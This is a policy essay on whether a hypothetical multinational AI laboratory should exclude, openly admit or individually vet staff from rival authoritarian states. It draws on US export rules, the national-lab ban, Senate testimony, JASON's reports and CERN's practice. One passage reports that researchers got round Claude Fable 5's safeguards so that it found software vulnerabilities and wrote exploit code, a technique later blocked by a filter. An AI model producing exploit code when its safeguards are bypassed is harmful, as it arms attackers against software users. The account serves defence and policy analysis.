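# Vetting staff from rival authoritarian states in shared frontier research facilities

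## Why staffing a shared laboratory is a security problem

Some research facilities at the leading edge of a technology employ citizens of several countries. When one of those countries is a rival state, meaning an authoritarian state that competes strategically with the others, the facility has to decide which of that state's citizens to admit, which parts of the work to open to them, and how to vet them. Vetting means any examination of a person's background, ties and conduct, made before or during access to something sensitive. Governments have dealt with this problem for decades in physics and nuclear laboratories, and most of the evidence concerns China and Russia. The same problem arises in proposals to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in an international project.

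Suppose that the United States, China and several other countries jointly own an AI laboratory on American soil, though no such laboratory exists. A Chinese engineer at a university in Beijing applies for a job there working on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. China is her home state and the United States is the host state, and both will take an interest in her application. She may have answered an advertisement, or the Chinese government may have chosen her and may keep employing her while she works at the laboratory, an arrangement known as secondment. American security officers could ask for an indices check, which is a search of US intelligence and FBI records for information on a named person. If she has spent her whole life in China, the search may well find nothing, which would be little evidence for or against her.

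An American who applied to work near Chinese secrets would face the same suspicion. China has been considering limits on overseas access to its most advanced AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), and officials have talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.

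### Nationality, affiliation, loyalty and pressure

An engineer's passport establishes only her nationality. It doesn't establish her institutional affiliation (who employs her, who pays for her research and who trained her), her loyalty (whose interests she would serve if they came into conflict) or her exposure to pressure (what somebody could do to her or to people she cares about). The four tend to go together, so people often treat one as proof of another. But she might detest the government in Beijing and still have parents in Chengdu whom it could threaten, and an American colleague with no foreign ties might sell the model weights for money.

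The best-known case of atomic espionage shows that people can spy for a country they are not citizens of. Klaus Fuchs was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that Fuchs was a German refugee with British citizenship and that several of the other atomic spies were Americans. A ban on Soviet citizens would have stopped none of the people Belfield names. This is weaker evidence against such bans than it looks, because the project recruited few if any Soviet citizens, so Soviet intelligence had to find its sources among the people already inside.

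Security rules usually mix the four. Belfield writes that many government facilities require staff to be citizens or even native-born, and to have no close friends or family in adversarial states whom someone could threaten. The first requirement is about nationality and the second is about pressure. The US government's clearance guidelines separate them better. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, their factors include foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability.

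It can be hard to tell which of the four applies, even with a great deal of information about one person. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, with hiding a recording device in a conference room, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). He pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets on which his wife and infant son left the country, as CBS News reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. His lawyer says that the official is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). A brother-in-law in the armed forces is a relative, a link to a state institution and a possible channel of pressure, and an employer cannot tell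 from the tickets alone which of these mattered, if any did. The defence also argues that investigators have found no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. A judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond in November, as Bot Mutiny reported in *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). By early December prosecutors were asking for the bond to be revoked, citing his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

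### Clearance, access approval and the deemed export rule

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information up to a stated level. The inquiry behind it can be intrusive. Belfield mentions questions about finances, sexual preferences and drug habits, and afterwards the holder may need permission to attend a scientific conference abroad. An access approval only permits a person to enter a site, or to use unclassified information or technology. A laboratory can employ many foreigners on access approvals alone, so a long record of hiring them doesn't show that any government has cleared them.

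Commercial AI work is mostly unclassified, so the engineer would need only an access approval. If the owners agreed to classify the weights, she would need a clearance, but a single government grants a clearance and several governments share this laboratory.

In the United States, the deemed export rule largely governs access to unclassified technology. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country counts as an export to that person's country of nationality, according to *Deemed Exports*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A release can be a conversation or a look at a set of plans, according to *Deemed Export*, guidance from SLAC, a US national laboratory. The employer must get a BIS licence first, but only if sending the same technology to the person's home country would require one, under the guidelines in BIS's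 *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*. A laboratory might therefore be free to explain a technique to a Dutch engineer but need a licence to explain it to a Chinese one. The rule does not cover releases to US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status, such as refugees. It also does not cover fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish.

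The deemed export rule goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. If the engineer moved to Toronto and became a Canadian permanent resident, the rule would ordinarily treat her as Canadian. The separate regulations on arms exports, known as ITAR, would still treat her as Chinese as well, because they count every citizenship a person holds or has held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. An American green card would exempt her from the deemed export rule altogether, even with her parents still in Chengdu. BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties only when a person's status is uncertain, though these are closer to what a security officer would want to know.

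In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to whole models, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two newest, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everybody, including its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after about two weeks of negotiation, but Just Security warns that the same could happen to any laboratory's next model. A joint laboratory on American soil would also face that risk, unless its founding treaty exempted it from US export law.

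### What the laboratory has to protect

The weights are the obvious target, and in one respect the easiest to guard, because they are files that can be kept on a few well-defended servers. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises a 2024 study that the security company's chief executive wrote with the research organisation RAND. The summary identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and describes five levels of defence. In 2024 Belfield judged that no AI company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and its own disloyal staff, though state intelligence services would be harder to stop.

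Training methods are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods alone halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. Yet some of the most valuable methods can be passed on in a few sentences. Participants in the study's workshop thought that even the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The study drew on 20 specialists, who rated human routes, such as recruiting an insider, as highly feasible for every class of attacker from the weakest to the strongest. These are expert judgements, not counts of actual thefts,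 but they fit what prosecutors allege at OpenAI. The company reported no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed weights or source code, but a recorder behind a television would pick up conversations.

Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. China has the engineers but is short of chips, so methods that save computing power are especially valuable to it. American courts have already dealt with theft of know-how for China's benefit. In early 2026 the Justice Department announced that Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, had been convicted of economic espionage and stealing confidential AI technology. Prosecutors argued that he meant to help China develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

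Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main remedy is compartmentation, which means dividing the work so that each person can reach only the part they need. Against the most capable states, they would add isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on travel and communication. A company can adopt all these measures if it accepts slower work. They would be more damaging in a joint laboratory, because the countries would have set it up so that their researchers could work together.

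An AI laboratory also holds unreleased models. According to Just Security, these are usually more capable and less restricted than the public versions, and a person with ordinary access can use them without stealing anything. A tester who asks such a model about weapons may receive controlled information that was not already in any file. Restricting access to documents does not prevent this, so the article recommends that laboratories log staff's questions and the models' answers.

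An intruder may also want to alter a model's weights rather than steal them, as SecurityWeek observed in its coverage of the 2024 study. Among co-owners, tampering could well be the more serious threat. If the founding agreement gives every member state the use of the finished model, a Chinese engineer who copies it gives Beijing something it partly has already. But if she changes how the model behaves and nobody notices, the other owners will keep relying on a model that serves one member state. Physical security can't prevent this, because the people who train a model have to be able to change it.

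### Who would share staff

Existing proposals for international AI projects differ most over whether to include this engineer's country. The most detailed is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The project would encrypt the model's weights, if technically feasible, and split them among the founders so that no single government could take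 the model for itself.

China is not a founder because Forethought presumes Washington would refuse. But the plan encourages China to join later, and the draft treaty invites it by name. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Forethought presents all this as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

Membership on these terms would give Beijing a financial stake and, if it contributed more than one percent of the investment, a seat on the board. It would not necessarily give the engineer a job on the project. The project would contract the development work to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which hire under American export law. Forethought concedes that more participants could make information security harder. But it plans against theft by states outside the project, which would no longer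 include China if it joined.

Belfield would avoid the problem by excluding adversaries. His proposed partnership consists of the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. The computing clusters would be on American territory, and the US national security community would be in charge of physical, cyber and personnel security. He grants that scientific collaborations such as the particle physics laboratory CERN include adversaries, but says this research has little military use. For frontier AI, he considers the risks of espionage and model theft very high, and he calls a joint US-China project "neither feasible nor desirable". The partnership would instead make agreements with adversaries and might share redacted test results with them. He considers even an allied project less secure than a purely national one.

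Other proposals would include China from the start, and one of them is for a laboratory that the United States and China would run jointly. Forethought acknowledges that its own plan has a drawback compared with a project led by the United Nations, because it is less likely to include China, and excluding China could lead to racing or conflict.

### Four answers to the applicant

If China takes part, the laboratory has to answer the engineer's letter. It could refuse her and every other national of a rival state, on the ground that her home state can put pressure on her and no inquiry can rule that out. It could hire her without a clearance and keep the work open, so that there is little for her to steal. It could investigate her as an individual and use her contacts and conduct to decide how much access she gets to the model weights. Or it could share results, divide the work and arrange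 the facility so that no one person, Chinese or American, has to be trusted with enough to do serious harm.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Individual screening is worth little unless it can find spies, and spies are rare. The base rate, the share of people screened who really are spies, may be so low that most of the people flagged are innocent. The case for exclusion depends on how much talent a laboratory would lose and whether nationality predicts espionage well enough to justify the loss. An open laboratory must do without secrets, which is easier to imagine in particle physics than in a field where a few sentences can be worth years of work. Dividing the work assumes that people can still do research together when they are not allowed to discuss all of it. Two other questions are who clears staff when several governments own the laboratory, and what an authoritarian government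 would demand from the laboratory, and from its own citizens working there, before it let them come.

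## The case for excluding nationals of rival states

A laboratory could refuse the engineer because she is a Chinese citizen without thinking badly of her. James Risch, a Republican senator from Idaho who wants such people kept out, made this point in February 2025, when the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources questioned three former officials about foreign scientists at the US national laboratories. He argued that an engineer from China may have no bad intentions, but that whatever she learns belongs to the Chinese Communist Party once she goes home. The hearing record, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025), contains much of the argument for exclusion and a fair amount of the argument against it.

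Supporters of exclusion argue that the Chinese government can order its citizens to hand over what they know, and can threaten their relatives if an order doesn't work. A background check won't reveal the threat, which may come years later. If the threat works, the laboratory can't get its secrets back. Nobody can tell in advance which Chinese nationals will face such a threat or give in to it, so they conclude that the laboratory should refuse them all. The same reasoning would apply to Russians or Iranians, though nearly all of the American debate has been about China.

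### What Chinese law requires

Supporters of exclusion often begin by citing Chinese law. Mike Lee, the committee's Republican chairman, said at the hearing that China legally compels its citizens to disclose information that could serve its strategic goals. Paul Dabbar, who ran the Energy Department's science programmes during Donald Trump's first term, testified that what he called the National Security Law requires Chinese citizens to hand over all information when the state directs them to. IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026) reports that Lee and Senator Tom Cotton instead cited the National Intelligence Law in a June 2026 letter, which asked the Energy Secretary how the department's security rules took account of it. Nobody who spoke at the hearing quoted the text of either law.

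The most important provision is Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. This duty is broad, but narrower than Lee's version, because Article 7 does not tell citizens to volunteer whatever might be useful. It also does not specify what an intelligence officer may demand of an engineer living in California, or what happens to her if she refuses. The words "in accordance with the law" might limit the duty to demands that another Chinese law authorises, but they might also be a formality, since the courts that would enforce this limit answer to the Communist Party.

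I doubt that much depends on which reading is right.

The case for exclusion rests mainly on the pressure a rival state can put on its nationals, rather than on their legal duty to help its intelligence services. If China repealed Article 7, its security services could still visit the engineer's parents, whereas a legal duty that nobody could enforce would have little influence on someone living abroad. The American ban described below also covers Russians, North Koreans and Iranians, and nobody at the hearing cited those countries' intelligence laws to justify it.

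### Pressure on relatives

The most detailed account of this pressure is in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study of how the United States could secure a national project to build AI far more capable than people. Harris and Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, including intelligence professionals and researchers at leading AI companies. Their intelligence sources said that China starts with smaller measures, such as limiting the healthcare or career of a relative of the person being pressured. If that fails, the sources said, it may confiscate property, then imprison relatives or make them disappear, and finally intimidate the person in the United States.

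A former national security executive told Harris and Harris that Chinese students in a Berkeley dormitory panicked when a power cut left it without internet, because they had to check in with someone at set times. A student who missed a check-in might find that "your mom's insulin medicine doesn't show up". The story is third-hand, since the executive heard it from counterintelligence staff, who had heard it from the dormitory's resident adviser. Harris and Harris do not name the executive or any student, and the detail about insulin may be the executive's own illustration.

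The hearing added little. Risch said that China does "bad, bad things" to the families of people who become Americans, but chose not to elaborate. Anna Puglisi, formerly the US government's senior counterintelligence officer for East Asia, agreed that the pressure on Chinese nationals at the laboratories is immense. She had faced legal threats over her research, and Lee reasoned that if China tries this on an American, it can do far more to its own citizens. This is plausible, and people who know of particular cases may be unable to discuss them in public. But neither the speakers nor Harris and Harris identified a scientist who gave up secrets to protect a relative. Their accounts are better evidence that China can apply such pressure than of how often it does so to researchers or how often it works.

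Harris and Harris take the threat very seriously but don't recommend exclusion. They write that Chinese researchers have been invaluable to American technology, and that a national project would have to find a way to "vet, clear, and hire" the best people from abroad. The vetting they propose would be intrusive, with detailed questions about where a person's family lives, and security staff would monitor communications afterwards.

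### Later pressure and lasting losses

Background checks mostly cover a person's past. An indices check can turn up a criminal record or evidence of espionage, but it will find no evidence of espionage by someone whom no intelligence service has yet approached. Anthropic gave a similar warning before its stock market listing in November 2026, telling investors that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

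Investigators can at least identify who would be easy to threaten. They can check every year whether an engineer has parents in Chengdu or a flat in Beijing. But most Chinese citizens have relatives in China. If the laboratory treated a parent there as disqualifying, individual screening would exclude nearly the same people as a ban. Otherwise, the laboratory would be accepting the risk that worries supporters of exclusion.

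The damage from one failure depends on what the engineer could reach. Harris and Harris argue that a rival who steals a model's weights immediately wipes out the owner's lead in basic training. The thief may even pull ahead, because it can add its own discoveries and unspent training budget to the stolen model. The owner can't withdraw the copy. The owner might still get better results from the same model by running it on more chips, so Harris and Harris want the United States to keep a large lead in computing power.

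They also think it safest to assume that China already knows every important training method at the American AI companies. If so, excluding Chinese staff now would protect only future discoveries, which they consider well worth protecting. But under this assumption, past losses are a poor guide to how much exclusion would protect. The assumption also doesn't specify how the methods got out, and the report describes hacking and careless talk as well as disloyal staff.

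### The ban at the nuclear weapons laboratories

In June 2024 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted unanimously to bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all the Energy Department's national laboratories unless they had a waiver or US permanent residence. *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia* (Ambrose, 2024) reports the department's reply that this would significantly affect its laboratories. The House of Representatives preferred a ban at only the security laboratories. The Biden White House opposed even that, arguing that it would hamper work with Chinese and Russian experts to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and that existing screening kept visitors away from protected information.

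Congress adopted the narrower version in December 2024 and dropped Cuba. The ban took effect on 15 April 2025 and is now section 6222 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*. It covers the three laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia), nuclear weapons factories, and sites that support the navy's reactors. It applies only to facilities that directly serve the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. Ambrose (2024) reported in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* that Congress's explanatory statement allows the department to partition places that do both weapons work and basic science, such as the National Ignition Facility.

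Los Alamos cancelled the physical and electronic access of people it had already approved. Its neutron research centre still accepts proposals from teams that include citizens of the four countries, provided the team also has other members, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *NDAA*. The citizens of those four countries can't come to the site or log in. So a Chinese physicist can help design an experiment there and presumably read the published results, but somebody else has to run it.

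Cotton, Lee and three other Republicans want to go further. Their bill, the US Senate's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025), or GATE Act, would cover all 17 national laboratories, most of which do not work mainly on weapons. In August 2026 the bill had not become law, and Representative Pat Harrigan was leading a House version, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026).

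| | Ban in force since April 2025 | GATE Act, Senate text of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, Russia, North Korea, Iran | The same four and Cuba |
| Places | Non-public areas that directly support the nuclear weapons agency | All national laboratories, including their information and technology |
| People exempt | US citizens and permanent residents, international nuclear inspectors, participants in some non-proliferation exchanges | US citizens and permanent residents |
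| Test for a waiver | Admission serves US national security and reveals no classified data | Benefits to the United States outweigh the security and economic risks |
| Notice to Congress | At least 30 days before admission | Within 30 days after the waiver |

To grant a waiver under the existing ban, the background review must also have found no "previously unreported affiliation" with the military or intelligence services of any of the four countries. Read literally, this penalises concealment more than affiliation, since an applicant who had declared past service in the Chinese army would not automatically be disqualified. The GATE Act has no such condition, but it would require the Energy Secretary to consult a senior FBI counterintelligence official.

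Neither rule would suit a laboratory that China partly owned. Waivers are meant for a few exceptional visitors to an American facility, but here the Energy Secretary would have to certify that admitting each Chinese staff member was good for the United States. China would be unlikely to fund a project on those terms.

### How many people have access

At the hearing Cotton said that one in five foreign scientists in the national laboratories was Chinese or Russian. His figures were for fiscal 2023, when about 40,000 foreign citizens, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, were approved for access to the laboratories' "premises, information, or technology", though some may never have visited. Ambrose presumes that many of those approved used the scientific user facilities, shared research instruments that the department has long opened to outside scientists.

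According to the senators' letter of June 2026, Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits and held about 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs in fiscal 2025. They also used the user facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. These figures can't be added up to give a number of people, because one researcher could hold an assignment and use an instrument several times. The two sets of figures therefore don't show whether Chinese access rose or fell between 2023 and 2025. The Washington Free Beacon reported the 1,900 visits as 1,900 visitors. It treated older figures from Senator Joni Ernst's office similarly, describing them first as nearly 30,000 trips by Chinese, Iranian and Russian citizens and then as 28,028 Chinese nationals, 304 Iranians and 1,608 Russians.

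Cotton and Lee call their numbers a "systemic exposure" of the laboratories. The numbers show that a complete ban would disrupt a great deal of work, but they are a poor measure of exposure because they don't separate a crystallographer measuring a protein from an engineer working on export-controlled technology. The senators seem to have recognised this, since they ask in the same letter whether Chinese nationals can access controlled technology.

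### The dispute at the Senate hearing

The witnesses disagreed less about the threat than about whether access should be allowed or refused by default. Dabbar wanted all 17 laboratories to refuse it by default, with waivers for exceptions. Existing rules required officials to approve dealings with China, but he had heard that much of this authority had passed down to the laboratories. An employee who was a Chinese citizen might even be able to recommend a visiting group from China. Cotton added that laboratory directors tend to be scientists who compete for talent, and that someone turned away by one laboratory can apply to another. Dabbar recalled a Chinese national who had used a job at one national laboratory to join an important quantum project at a Commerce Department institute. The best practical argument for a ban based on nationality is probably that it would remove much of this discretion.

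Some of Dabbar's examples point to rules about conduct rather than exclusion by nationality. He said that when he took office, the department allowed its researchers to work for China at the same time, and that his team found many doing so, including some on joint nuclear weapons work. He gave no public details to support this alarming claim. The department responded by banning participation in Chinese recruitment programmes, and the ban applies to Americans too.

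Geraldine Richmond, who held a similar post under Joe Biden, agreed that Chinese theft was a serious danger, but she didn't want to restrict staff working on open science that they would publish anyway. She also didn't think Chinese citizens were the only people China could recruit. She had herself received a letter offering $40,000 for an hour's work, and the department had just dismissed many employees who might need the money. Martin Heinrich, the committee's senior Democrat, said that financial distress was probably the leading warning sign. He also recalled that Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe had come to the Manhattan Project from countries that were America's enemies in the Second World War.

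Angus King, an independent senator, asked for something between a total ban and indifference to the risk. Puglisi proposed a faster route for foreign researchers who accept clear rules in advance, supported by a national centre to supply universities and laboratories with open-source information about possible partners. She told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that "closing our eyes or closing our doors" would only benefit China. She supported the main factual claim behind exclusion, that Chinese scientists face heavy pressure, but rejected the policy.

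Cotton also complained that access is not reciprocal, since thousands of Chinese and Russian scientists enter American laboratories while virtually no Americans enter theirs. Risch said he had never met anyone who had set foot in a Chinese laboratory, and Richmond replied that she had toured some in 2010. Reciprocity affects what the United States gets in return for risking theft, though not how likely a Chinese engineer is to steal something. A joint laboratory could meet this objection if American staff saw as much of China's work as Chinese staff saw of America's.

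The public record on this is limited. None of the witnesses still worked for the department or its laboratories. Heinrich complained that the committee had always discussed the subject in classified sessions and that senators could not properly respond to some of the testimony in public.

### The June 2026 order and foreign staff

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic went much further than a ban on nationals of rival states. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter raised the danger that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Yet the order treated a British engineer at Anthropic no differently from a Chinese one. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* said that if the policy spread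 to other companies, developing the most advanced models might become unprofitable or even illegal, because so many foreigners work on them.

The immediate cause was a technique researchers at Amazon had found for getting round the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, not a concern about staff. The technique got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company tested older and weaker models and found that they could do the same. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that more than 100 security specialists asked the government to withdraw the order, warning that it took useful defensive tools away while Chinese models were only months behind. Before the department lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a filter that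 blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, quicker warnings about misuse and more joint research. It announced no commitments about foreign employees, and the settlement created no general rule for them. The episode therefore provides no evidence on whether excluding foreign staff prevents theft. But the order aimed at foreigners also shut out Americans, which shows that it can be hard to exclude people by nationality at short notice.

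US officials considered barring foreign employees at American AI companies from the most advanced models, but industry objections kept the rule out of an executive order in early June, according to reporting by The Information that Just Security cites. At about the same time, a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing companies secure their models, including through personnel vetting. Chinese employees still face tighter restrictions than most other foreigners. The government's policy under the arms export regulations is to deny licences for them, so a company may have to keep them away from tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model.

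Constantin reports that by November Anthropic had recruited people from the US intelligence community to watch for risks among its staff, and that it told the Financial Times it strictly vetted personnel and controlled their access. These measures can apply to Americans as well as foreigners.

### The exemption for permanent residents

The ban at the weapons laboratories and the GATE Act both exempt permanent residents of the United States, as does the deemed export rule. The Chinese engineer could enter under either if she had a green card, but her parents would be no safer. The argument from family pressure therefore doesn't justify excluding her before she gets the card and admitting her afterwards.

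Cotton told the hearing that he was not talking about people who had become citizens or even permanent residents. The distinction is defensible, because a permanent resident has passed an immigration check and can stay in the United States if she defies Beijing, while an engineer on a temporary visa may have to go back and face the consequences. But Risch argued that Chinese scientists can't stay, because of what would happen to their families. Richmond's figures suggest that most do stay, with 88 percent of Chinese graduates still in the country after five years and 81 percent after ten. If Risch is right about the families, the scientists who settle in America are the ones whose relatives are in most danger, and both measures let those scientists in.

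Harris and Harris write that China also pressures American citizens of Chinese origin, particularly those with family or money in China. A rule based on vulnerability to this pressure would have to cover them, and it would have to admit a Chinese citizen with no relatives or property there. Harris and Harris expect constitutional obstacles to dealing with such insider threats. A laboratory that adopted the rule would also have to investigate each person's ties, which a nationality ban is supposed to make unnecessary.

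Supporters of a ban can reply that it needn't catch everybody to be useful. If Chinese citizens on temporary visas are easier to threaten than other staff, keeping them out lowers the risk, and a passport takes seconds to check. This argument is reasonable but weaker than the one about compulsion and families, which was supposed to justify refusing every Chinese citizen regardless of how many steal secrets. The weaker argument depends on how much more often visa holders steal secrets than their colleagues do, and on how much the laboratory loses by refusing those who wouldn't.

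## The case for open staffing without clearances

At the Senate hearing, Geraldine Richmond objected to restricting staff who work on science that they will publish anyway. The same objection is the basis of a much older policy. Its supporters would let the Chinese engineer work without a clearance on anything the laboratory intends to publish, because the Chinese government can read the paper when it comes out. If some of the work would be dangerous in Chinese hands, they would have a government classify it and move it to a site restricted to people with clearances. They accept that some staff may be untrustworthy, but assume that this matters much less in an open laboratory.

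Some supporters of open staffing also value openness for its own sake. The Science4Peace Forum, which particle physicists and other scientists set up after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, wants fundamental science to be independent of geopolitics. Forum members Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues argue in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) that working only with countries that share one's political values breeds mistrust and further conflict. A government could reject this argument and still accept that published results aren't worth guarding.

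### Directive 189

The United States adopted a version of this policy during the Cold War. Officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting military technology from American universities, and in 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson of Cornell University investigated. It found that a great deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities or open scientific communication. In September 1985 Ronald Reagan issued the policy as National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*.

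The directive covers fundamental research that the federal government pays for at colleges, universities and laboratories, but not proprietary research or industrial development. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government must classify the work. Each agency must consider whether to classify the work before it awards a grant, and must review its grants periodically afterwards.

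A project is therefore either classified or open, and on an open project nobody has to decide how far to trust a particular Chinese student. In 1985, a commentator in Physics Today welcomed the directive because it freed scientists from an intolerable choice between academic freedom and a reputation as loyal, law-abiding citizens.

Corson's panel had been less categorical, identifying a small "gray area" of university research that called for limited restrictions short of classification. The directive has no such category, but it allows restrictions under US statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. Export controls have complicated the policy because they apply to some unclassified research.

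### JASON's advice

The fullest recent defence of the directive is *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), a report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, had asked JASON whether some fields should be less open. JASON reviewed classified evidence and concluded that foreign governments were using rewards, deception, coercion and theft to obtain research. It thought China's efforts were probably the largest and best organised, and that the threat was growing, though nobody could say how common any of this was. Some JASON members had seen foreign scholars pass on sensitive information from their research groups.

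JASON still advised against closing any field. It thought that American science needed foreign researchers, and that no sensible boundary could be drawn around a field such as AI, which extends into biology, chemistry, physics and engineering. It also distrusted the government's intermediate label, "controlled unclassified information", which already had 125 categories, including one for surveys of pesticide producers. It preferred "high walls" around narrow areas, meaning classification.

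JASON still wanted foreign scholars to disclose their affiliations, degrees and courses, and the full terms of any scholarship, including any duty to report to their home state. American researchers would disclose foreign positions and income. Universities would treat concealment as misconduct, as they do plagiarism. The NSF agreed to the recommendations in March 2020 (Ambrose, 2020, *NSF Responds to JASON Research Security Report*).

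Disclosure is a mild form of vetting, and it depends on people telling the truth. JASON acknowledged that universities and agencies audit these declarations only occasionally and usually discover false ones through tips. A scholar under pressure from Chinese intelligence is unlikely to mention it on a form. Disclosure works better for a professor with a second salary in Wuhan, because other people can find out about it.

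The NSF later asked for more detailed advice, and JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) returned to Corson's gray area. The group recommended judging projects rather than fields, since two projects on quantum sensors can have different military uses. Most basic research would need no protection. A few sensitive projects might need security training, better computer security or more frequent reports. For even fewer, the NSF could restrict who takes part or require approval before publication.

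JASON urged caution about these last restrictions, partly because a project loses its export-law exemption for fundamental research if its researchers accept limits on publication or on the citizenship of participants. A university that barred Chinese citizens from an otherwise open project could therefore need export licences for some of its other foreign staff.

JASON was also less hopeful about working with China in its 2024 report. It wrote that Beijing was directing fundamental research towards military needs and restricting the flow of information out of the country, which might severely limit the benefits of collaborating with Chinese organisations. But it judged that the principles of the 1985 directive remained valid.

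JASON reasons in part that early research takes a long time to become useful. Physicists once hoped that specially structured materials would make objects invisible. Large invisibility cloaks proved unfeasible, but the research contributed to antennas for 5G phones. JASON argues that closing off such work too early delays useful inventions and prolongs work on hopeless ones, because fewer outsiders can point out the flaws. Anyone who steals an early result must also spend heavily to turn it into a weapon.

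This delay protects physics much better than AI, where a rival with enough chips can use a stolen training method directly in its next model. JASON acknowledged that in rare cases even very early research might deserve protection because of its exceptional importance to national security. The most valuable AI training methods seem good candidates for such protection.

### How CERN works without clearances

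The founding treaty of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, requires openness. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its experimental and theoretical results or otherwise make them generally available. A laboratory that follows these rules should have no classified information, so its staff need no clearances.

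Outside researchers generally come to CERN through their institutes. A government signs a cooperation agreement, its institutes sign memoranda of understanding with particular experiments, and CERN issues passes to their staff. If CERN did AI research, an engineer could come as a member of her Beijing university, and CERN would not need to investigate her loyalty. She would lose access when the agreements ended, unless she found an employer in another country.

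The arrangement continued through the Cold War. According to CERN Courier's *CERN-JINR reciprocal observers* (2015), CERN exchanged staff and equipment throughout the period with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international organisation that opened at Dubna, near Moscow, in 1956. Altmann and colleagues write that CERN didn't exclude scientists by country even then. They know of one exception before the war in Ukraine, when CERN excluded Serbia and Montenegro in 1993 to comply with a mandatory UN Security Council decision.

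### The break with Russia

Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN suspended Russia's observer status. In June 2022 it stopped issuing passes to people from Russian and Belarusian institutes, though those who already had passes could keep working (Meduza, *Concerning CERN*, 2024). In December 2023 the CERN Council, made up of the member states, voted to let the cooperation agreements lapse. Belarus's ended in June 2024 and Russia's on 30 November 2024.

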